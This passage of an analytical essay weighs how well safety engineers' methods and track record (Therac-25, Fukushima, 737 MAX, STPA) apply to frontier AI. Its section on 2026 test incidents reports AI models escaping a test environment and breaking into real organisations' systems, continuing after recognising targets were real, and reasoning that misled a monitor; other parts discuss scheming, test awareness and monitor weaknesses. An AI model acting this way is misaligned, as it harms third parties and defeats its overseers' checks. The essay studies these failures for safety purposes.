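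| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still reasonably disagree | Experts suspect another cause of harm but cannot confirm it or rule it out |

Rae and colleagues checked their list of flaws against nine published reviews of risk assessments, and all but two appeared in at least one review. Some bad assessments are easy to recognise, such as one they saw that gave a mechanical containment system a failure probability of 10⁻⁷². The figure came from assuming that twelve bolts would fail independently. That works out at one in a million for each bolt, which seems sensible on its own.

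AECL's 1983 analysis would have scored badly on this scale even without hindsight, because its unexplained figures belong at level 1 and its omission of programming errors at level 2. The flaws in Boeing's analysis would have been harder to catch. A reviewer could have spotted the outdated limits in the hazard table only by comparing it with the current design, and the assumption about pilots matched the FAA's own guidance.

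The model is least helpful on Fukushima, where the grade would have depended on the reviewer's view of the science. Rae and colleagues use the plant to illustrate a mismatch between assessment and reality, which is a level 2 flaw. But in 2008, a reviewer who doubted the government's earthquake assessment could have called the omitted earthquake a suspected but unproven cause, which is level 4.

Reviewers also disagree in practice. When several experts reviewed a US government risk assessment of gluten in food, one found mainly level 1 flaws and another mainly level 4 flaws. The model gives reviewers a shared list to argue from, but nobody has shown that a high grade predicts a low accident rate.

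### Warnings that came to nothing

Investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident, but not in the files of machines that work. Comparing the three accidents may therefore make dissenters seem right more often than they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design rests on 100 assumptions, two of them dangerous, and that engineers question 90% of the dangerous assumptions and 30% of the harmless ones. They will question about 31 assumptions, of which about two are dangerous. If a dangerous assumption causes an accident, investigators will find an ignored warning nine times out of ten. Before the accident, however, an assumption that engineers had questioned had only about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% for any assumption in the design.

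A 6% chance that a questioned assumption is dangerous is a good reason to spend an afternoon testing it in a simulator, but a weak reason to cancel an aircraft. If the engineers had questioned only 5% of the harmless assumptions, the chance would be about 27%. Inquiries rarely report how often the same engineers questioned assumptions that turned out to be harmless, so readers usually can't tell which situation the engineers were in.

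Downer mentions a warning whose outcome was still unknown when he wrote. The lead author on a 2011 NRC flooding report said that the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina was almost certain to melt down if a dam upstream failed. He reportedly added that such an event, there or elsewhere, was hundreds of times more likely than the tsunami that hit Japan. If the tsunami was a once-in-1,000-years event and "hundreds" means two hundred, a dam failure should cause a meltdown about every five years. None happened between 2012 and 2026, which would have had about a 6% chance at that rate. He therefore probably exaggerated the comparison, unless he considered the tsunami much rarer than that. But his claim that a dam failure would almost certainly cause a meltdown at Oconee remains untested, and it could justify protecting the plant even if the dam never fails.

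Hindsight makes safeguards look more obvious than they were. Once a beam has fired with the turntable in the wrong place, it is easy to see the need for an independent position check. The Hamilton consultant's request for one is stronger evidence that the need could be foreseen than a later expert's opinion, because he made it before most of the overdoses. The clinic could also act on his request without knowing whether he was usually right.

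### Whether STPA would have found the hazards

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argues that engineers need a different method. Accidents can happen when every component works as specified, so a search for component failures will miss some of them. Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous commands and interactions as well as failures. Analysts take four main steps:

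1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. They draw a diagram of what controls what, including people and software, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They ask what could lead a controller to do this, including wrong or misleading feedback.

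vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show how this works on software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust during an abandoned takeoff. The same command would be dangerous in flight. The analysts therefore look for conditions in which the software would register an airborne aircraft as being on the ground and its engine as stuck, even with no broken parts.

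On the Therac-25, STPA would have led analysts to ask how the computer could have the wrong turntable position, and probably to request an independent check. On the 737 MAX, a feedback diagram would have shown that one sensor supplied MCAS, the stick shaker and the captain's instruments, but not how many seconds a pilot needs to respond. STPA would have helped least at Fukushima because it cannot determine how large an earthquake to expect, although analysts could have used it to study how little TEPCO told its regulator.

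Leveson and her colleagues criticised aviation's standard process before the MAX crashes. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson wrote in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (2015) that complex automation made flawed requirements and harmful interactions harder to recognise. This fairly describes what later went wrong with MCAS, but the warning was general and would also apply to many aircraft that have not crashed.

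*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more direct evaluation, sponsored by the FAA. The participants were about twenty specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, and the UN's aviation agency. They wrote down the questions a new method should answer, then learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard process. The organisers did not show them reports of what had gone wrong with those systems in service until they had finished.

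The participants found three ways in which software could shut down both engines. One required two failures, another required one, and the third required no failure, only a pilot moving the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The organisers then revealed that engine-control software had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, without causing an accident. After the 2018 landing, the crew could not restart the engines and mechanics found no broken part. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those the participants had found.

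This is good evidence that STPA can uncover serious flaws that certification missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than a second careful review with the usual methods, because no second group of regulators did one. The engine software was also a familiar example, since Rolls-Royce had applied STPA to a similar system by 2014, after two years of flight tests, and found a catastrophic flaw and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Success on a type of system with known flaws does not show how many hazards STPA would miss elsewhere, and the evaluation reports no false-alarm rate.

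Thomas and Van Houdt also cite a comparison in which people with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws in the Rolls-Royce system, while teams using the normal process overlooked them. This comparison is closer to a controlled test, but their source is a workshop presentation by Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Van Houdt was one of the evaluation's FAA sponsors.

Most of the evaluation's main findings are survey answers. All the participants said STPA was better at identifying assumptions about software and people. Asked whether it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These percentages fit sixteen respondents, of whom eleven said yes. They answered after long discussions of what had gone wrong with MCAS, so the result is weak evidence that they would have found the problem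 in 2016.

A better method also might not change what companies disclose. The participants observed that manufacturers have little incentive to tell regulators about new concerns found with STPA. STPA also does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show that the remaining hazards are rare enough to accept. It is therefore better suited to supporting a warning about a system than a decision that the system is safe enough to use.

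STPA's results also depend on the people who use it. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team needs a facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects, and that success is limited without one. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a lack of training and of review plans among the faults of an unsuccessful project. These requirements are sensible, but defenders could blame any hazard that STPA missed on a poor facilitator, and outsiders would again need a way to tell good analyses from bad ones beforehand.

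## What safety engineers say about frontier AI

A few safety engineers have applied their field's methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They most often claim that developers skip established steps, and next most often that particular hazards exist. They rarely give numerical estimates of a risk, and they almost never forecast whether AI will reach some capability.

These authors may not be typical of their profession, because engineers who see nothing new in AI have little reason to write about it. They argue mostly from the practice of other industries and from what AI companies publish. None of their main works reports an experiment on a frontier model.

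### Steps that developers skip

Bloomfield and Rushby compared their eight-step account of safety engineering with the AI safety frameworks that companies and governments had published by 2024. They write as outsiders, "neither AI researchers nor developers". In their view, the frameworks relied on weak tests, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and then on adjusting the same model. No framework they examined discussed guards, which are independent components that check a system's behaviour while it runs. They name one exception, a research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, but it explicitly covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis.

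Safety engineers consider hazard analysis a bad step to leave out. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to build what the safety requirements specified. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers decided what could go wrong and what to require, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Part of this criticism is out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was describing classifiers and monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. These are guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, although that doesn't show how reliable they are.

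The frameworks also contain little detail about how companies look for hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found references to workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no structured method. Mylius, who did this work on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that an analysis has missed nothing important. That is probably right, but a structured analysis can also miss important hazards, as AECL's did when the company left software errors out of its fault tree.

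The most detailed complaint concerns safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written into their frameworks. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a major decision such as releasing a model. They are governance researchers, not safety engineers. In their sample safety case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and supports this mainly with test results.

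Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that such proposals use the name of an established method but leave out much of its substance. Feakins and Habli work on safety assurance at the University of York, and Morgan is at its law school. In established practice, engineers start the safety case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of service. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

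The comparison is less convincing for a trained model. An engineer can explain why a stronger blade makes an engine safer. But Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Developers can record the careful decisions they make during training, but they will find it harder to show that those decisions made the model safe.

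There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work led by Habli, but add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

### Borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued in a 2023 paper that AI developers misuse her field's vocabulary. They often equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. To a safety engineer, alignment is a requirement for what the system should do, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car may have to reach the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to change lanes if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

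In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies more sharply, accusing them of "safety revisionism". Both were at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind framework that derived a safety target from a safety case. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. If the developer's own safety case sets the limit, the developer decides how much risk other people must accept.

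Readers can check this complaint against the company's framework. The complaint is good evidence that companies use the terms loosely, but it does not show that their models are dangerous.

Khlaaf's two papers differ on FMEA and fault trees. The 2023 paper calls these methods unsuitable for AI because they assume that parts fail at random, whereas software fails because of design errors. The 2025 paper lists both among established activities that companies should not replace with red teaming. The positions are compatible if engineers apply the older methods to the equipment around a model and use something else for the model itself.

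### Hazards they name

Mylius carried an analysis through all four steps of STPA. The system was hypothetical. An AI company uses a model it does not fully trust to write code and run experiments, while other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius listed six possible losses and drew on a list of 18 hazards, then followed one loss, the company's intellectual property leaking out, through four unsafe actions chosen as illustrations. The causes included:

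- **Organisational pressure:** staff detect a problem but delay shutting the model down, because managers want the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- **A failed command:** the software tries to clear the model's memory, the command does not work, and nothing reports the failure.
- **A persuadable auditor:** the model convinces the person checking its work that something suspicious is harmless.

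Testing the model alone would probably not reveal the first two. The delayed shutdown also resembles TEPCO's 2008 decision to postpone precautions while it commissioned another study.

Mylius's analysis demonstrates the method more than it tests it. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be complete, so additional causes were easy to find. No second team analysed the same system with a different method, and Mylius accepts that other structured methods might find similar causes.

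McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, argue in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers cannot assess a model's risk without knowing its use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must not crush frail residents who move unpredictably, whereas in a factory the people most at risk may be maintenance staff. AI companies test for general abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. McDermid and colleagues would not call such an ability a hazard. They compare it to what aviation engineers call a particular risk, such as an engine bursting and cutting power, fuel and hydraulic lines together.

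Safety engineers also identify a hazard in using one AI model to check another. Two models trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses, so the second may miss the first one's errors, just as two cockpit sensors that share a power supply can fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes caused by malicious users. They would also consider unemployment, poorer work and a mass of mediocre information, and they think these could "reverse decades of human progress". They do not estimate how likely this is, and experience with flight controls is little help in judging a claim about economics and society.

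### Few numbers and fewer forecasts

None of these authors estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is consistent with their arguments, since Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. Most of the numbers they give are illustrations. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model produces harmfully biased text with a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, but she does not derive the range from data.

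In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk just below a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This limit is a target, not an estimate of the actual risk. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to confirm from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is this low.

McDermid and colleagues compare AI test results with the targets of traditional industries, which may allow only one unsafe failure in a million operations. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, have succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts. That rate appears to be at least 100,000 times higher, but it counts only deliberate attempts, while the industrial target covers all operations. If one request in 100,000 is a dangerous jailbreak attempt and 10% of those succeed, one request in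 a million is a successful jailbreak, which meets the traditional target. At a billion requests a day, that would still be 1,000 successful jailbreaks daily. How bad that is depends on what people do with the answers, which supports McDermid and colleagues' view that risk depends on context.

Risk assessments multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues suggest that human extinction or total loss of control would count as infinitely severe, so any chance of either, however small, would make the risk infinite. To address this, they propose a British rule that requires owners to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no finite cost is excessive if the harm is infinite, so the rule helps only if someone first assigns the catastrophe a finite value.

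Khlaaf and Myers West come closest to judging what AI can do. In April 2025, they described AI as persistently unreliable in military and critical uses, and dismissed claims about models acting autonomously as speculative. The other authors discuss possible future systems without predicting when anyone will build them, which is reasonable because hazard analysis is not a method for forecasting technology.

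### Equipment that may notice the test

A relay works the same way in a laboratory as in a reactor if the conditions are the same, so 3,000 clean trials are good evidence of how it will perform in service. An AI model may detect signs of a test and behave differently as a result, in which case the same trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The engineers disagree about whether this possibility belongs in a safety analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West object to claims that a model will not "autonomously" try to undermine safety measures. They say nobody has defined the terms precisely enough to verify such claims, and they would instead assess a particular system in a particular use.

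Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, as a hazardous event that a safety case should address. As an example of reducing such risks, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then accept the remaining risk. But those rates come from tests, so part of the improvement could be due to the model getting better at recognising tests.

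McDermid and colleagues take a position between these two. They doubt that an AI adviser could vouch for another model, especially if the model had learned to "game" its evaluation. They still think traditional methods can help if engineers adapt them and automate much of the work.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying less on understanding the model and putting a simpler, well-verified guard around it. They say black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, give "very low confidence". The Therac-20's interlocks were this kind of guard, and could stop the beam regardless of what the software did.

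Safeguards are harder to rely on when the system they contain pursues goals. A second monitor adds little if whatever fools the first usually fools it too. Floods and worn parts can also defeat several safeguards at once, but a system that pursues goals can search for a way past them.

The engineers differ on procedure too. McDermid and colleagues like the idea of a red team presenting regulators with a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Habli co-wrote both papers.

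### The 2026 test incidents

Several incidents in 2026 help test these arguments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August.

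In all four cases, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
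|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
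| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. It acknowledged that this is safe only if the test environment contains the models, but nobody had properly checked that the environment was isolated.

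In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its behaviour was reckless. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it continued in most reruns.

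Khlaaf's emphasis on defining where a system may operate holds up well. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement might have prevented the attacks. She and Myers West also dismissed autonomy as speculative. That position looks weaker, since the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human direction and caused real harm. However, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents are not evidence of deceptive alignment.

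An Anthropic test also gave some support to McDermid and colleagues' doubts about using AI to check AI. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The same bad reasoning drove the attack and disabled the check on it, much as one faulty sensor on the 737 MAX both caused the nose to pitch down and confused the pilots. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

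The follow-up tests were also hard to interpret because models can notice when they are being tested. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In one replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The newer models may be safer on the real internet than these figures suggest, but the test could not show whether they are.

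Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's models got past their isolation. In a separate case, however, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Whether anyone had warned

Checking that a test environment is really sealed is an ordinary engineering precaution. Yet none of the engineers' works described here appears to warn that AI companies were assuming isolation without verifying it.

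Mylius came closest. The failed memory command is the same kind of fault, one that goes unnoticed because nothing reports whether the safeguard worked. But the study covered only models already in use, not the earlier testing in which the incidents happened. STPA might well have found the open connection if someone had applied it to the tests.

Other authors had stated principles that covered the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby warned against drawing a system's boundary too narrowly, and Feakins and colleagues wanted evidence from a model's whole life. But those principles apply to almost everything an AI company does, so they do not count as predictions of this failure. Someone may have given a specific warning privately, as engineers did at TEPCO and Boeing. Much of the evidence in those cases emerged only through later investigations and court cases.

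Anthropic's own testing did not predict the incidents either. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such a test, and expects that other gaps remain.

### Anthropic's clearance and an outside check

Anthropic still gave its models a limited clearance in September. It judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and expected the safeguards on its released models to add protection. It also found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of those models, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

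That is evidence about the safeguards, but the judgment about ordinary use is harder to check. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company describes building tests that reflect how a model behaves in use as an open research problem. The clearance may be correct, but those audits give little reason to be confident in it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. None of the safety engineers' works described here draws on such access.

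## How far past failures should lower trust in these judgments

A safety argument can contain a mistake, and the chance of that is often much larger than the risk the argument is supposed to measure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

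P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The cockpit display whose fault tree may be missing a branch was an example of this calculation.

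### How often arguments fail

A one-in-1,000 estimate for the chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers are not retracted, so the share with serious errors should be higher.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. The decisive errors in the Therac-25, Fukushima and 737 MAX analyses were also in the models.

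The hardest term in the formula to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An analysis for RHIC, an American collider, put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see. RHIC had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in this reasoning. Nobody is left to make observations after their own planet is destroyed, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The researchers repaired the argument and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

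Errors in a safety argument are more dangerous for machines that handle lethal amounts of energy. When AECL's assumption about software proved wrong, nothing else on the Therac-25 reliably stopped the beam. For frontier AI, nobody knows how much danger a flawed safety argument would leave. Suppose a developer must keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 10⁻⁷, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, the yearly chance of a catastrophe given a flaw must be below 10⁻⁵, and the developer would need separate evidence for that.

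A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If they did shed it, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the danger to be real, but one mistake in the physics could undermine several of them at once, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two sensors.

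Even so, some probabilities are too small for any argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who co-wrote that study spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. It may be right to ignore the risk, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

The correction matters mainly for very small estimates, which it raises. A one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed hardly changes a risk estimate of 10%. When a disaster is judged virtually certain, the correction lowers the estimate.

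### Why the accidents count mostly against clearances

The Therac-25, Fukushima Daiichi and the 737 MAX were dangerous systems that someone judged acceptable. These false clearances are evidence that analysts miss dangers, but they don't show how often analysts raise false alarms.

This example uses hypothetical figures to show the effect of each kind of error. Suppose four analysts review a set of systems, 20% of which are dangerous.

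| Analyst | Share of dangerous systems flagged | Share of safe systems flagged | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Careless | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are dangerous. The eager analyst flags 140 of these and 160 of the 800 safe ones, so 47% of the warnings (140 of 300) are correct. The analyst clears the other 700 systems, of which 60 (9%) are dangerous.

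The reluctant analyst misses more than half of the dangerous systems and would look worse after a series of accidents. But this analyst's warnings deserve more attention, because they are seldom false alarms.

Even if engineers usually err towards optimism, the accidents do not justify giving their warnings extra credibility. That would require evidence that they rarely flag safe systems. Suppose we learn from the accidents that an analyst we thought was eager is in fact the careless one, who catches only 40% of dangerous systems, and we learn nothing new about false alarms. A clearance from that analyst now lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 16%, so it has lost most of its value. A warning has also become weaker, raising the chance from 20% to 33% instead of 47%.

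The personal risk of giving a warning provides some evidence of this kind. TEPCO's tsunami engineers told their own managers that the company might need an expensive wall. Employees in that position have reason to stay silent unless they are fairly sure, which makes them more like the reluctant analyst. An outside critic of AI companies risks less by giving a warning and may gain attention from it. The same engineer could be too optimistic as a manufacturer's employee and too pessimistic as a critic. Ord and colleagues expect this sort of bias on both sides, since advocates hope to find a technology safe and protesters hope to find it dangerous.

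A warning can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Decision makers often have only rough, disputed expert judgments, and doing nothing also has risks. This is a fair point, though *Challenger* is another case that people remember because the warning came true.

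The same work considers the objection that a frightening enough claim could then block almost anything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is weaker because it relies on probability estimates with little evidence behind them.

### When experience produces good judgment

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose quick judgments were often excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

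Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and the result then showed whether they were right. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

Hazard analysis is slow and deliberate rather than intuitive in this sense, but engineers still have to judge which earthquakes are credible or how quickly a pilot will react, and they need feedback to get better at this. Rae and Alexander (2017) applied similar reasoning to safety engineering in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. Major accidents are so rare that people who estimate their probability almost never find out whether they were right, so years of practice do not build skill.

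Rae and Alexander think expert judgment may deserve special standing for "well understood local causal mechanisms", such as how a structure carries a load. They expect experts to have the greatest advantage where a few physical laws from one field determine the result. The advantage can be small even with plenty of data. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating the kinds of death rates they dealt with at work.

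Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands. The older Therac machines' years without injuries were similarly misleading evidence about the Therac-25's software.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, because good and bad intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. But Klein found that engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their competence. The safety engineers who write about AI mostly fit this description, since they offer few probabilities or forecasts.

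People can also be expert at one part of a job and not another. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. So it would be a mistake to trust all of a safety engineer's views on AI equally.

### Judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted very high doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Later studies did not support the treatment. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

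Trespassing is easiest on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from several fields. Whether a company can safely release an AI model is one such question, because it involves the behaviour of trained models, computer security, how people will use the model, and the standards of a good safety argument. Safety engineers and AI researchers each specialize in only some of these areas.

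A trespasser's most promising defence is that their skills carry over to the other field, and experiments on learning give this mixed support. They could also claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that evidence from their own field settles the question, but neither claim is plausible here.

In an experiment first done in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys adjusted in fewer shots than the others. But children in Brazil who could do sums while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Skills seem to carry over best when the new task resembles the old one and the same principle governs both.

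A good record in AI would be the best evidence that safety engineers' skill carries over to it, but they do not yet have one. Success in another safety-critical industry is a weak substitute, especially if Downer is right that aviation engineers' skill at predicting reliability does not carry over even to nuclear reactors.

Experts can still contribute to another field without trespassing. Ballantyne objects to holding confident opinions about another field's questions, not to investigating them. He also treats conditional claims as part of the expert's own field. A safety engineer can therefore say that clean test results are weak evidence if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and leave AI researchers to establish whether models do this.

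Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know how to defer, and to whom.

### What carries over to AI

These conditions suggest different weights for four kinds of claim. The weights are judgments, since nobody has measured how accurate safety engineers are about AI.

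| Claim about AI | Engineers' record in their own fields | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested a particular assumption | Often good, though investigators mostly hear of the successes | High, if the claim names the assumption |
| The evidence does not support a clearance | Mixed | High on logic and statistics, lower on how models behave |
| A catastrophe has a particular probability | Poor for rare events | Very low |
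| AI will gain a particular ability by a given date | None | No more than any other informed outsider's view |

The Hamilton consultant asked good questions about a turntable, and Boeing's engineers did the same about a sensor. Similar questions are worth asking about AI, because every safety argument relies on untested assumptions. Once an engineer has named an assumption, other people can check it, so the value of naming it depends much less on the engineer's record.

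An engineer's silence is much weaker evidence than a warning. Safety engineers do not appear to have published any warning about the unverified isolation behind the 2026 test incidents. An engineer who reviews a system and finds no untested assumptions may still have missed some.

Part of judging whether the evidence supports a clearance is the same for any machine. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure are too few to show that the failure rate is as low as one in a million, whether the safeguard is a relay or an AI monitor. Safety engineers have long experience with this kind of reasoning.

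The trials may also not represent real use, because an AI model may realise it is being tested. People who study models know more about that.

An engineer's verdict that the evidence is inadequate also deserves more weight than a verdict that it is adequate, because a single important gap can justify a finding of inadequacy.

Engineers' estimates of the probability of rare accidents have often been wrong by large factors, even for familiar machines, and they have no better feedback on AI catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly against all such forecasts, on the grounds that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that when people have to choose, they have no alternative to rough estimates.

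A rough estimate can still support a decision that would be the same even if the estimate were far off, as with the verdict on the ammonia store. An estimate of 1% for an AI catastrophe is much less useful. If it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to near certainty, and few decisions would be the same at both ends.

Unlike catastrophes, frequent failures give engineers quick feedback. For example, a company can test a monitor on thousands of attempted attacks and count how many it misses. Engineers' estimates of miss rates could become quite accurate, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

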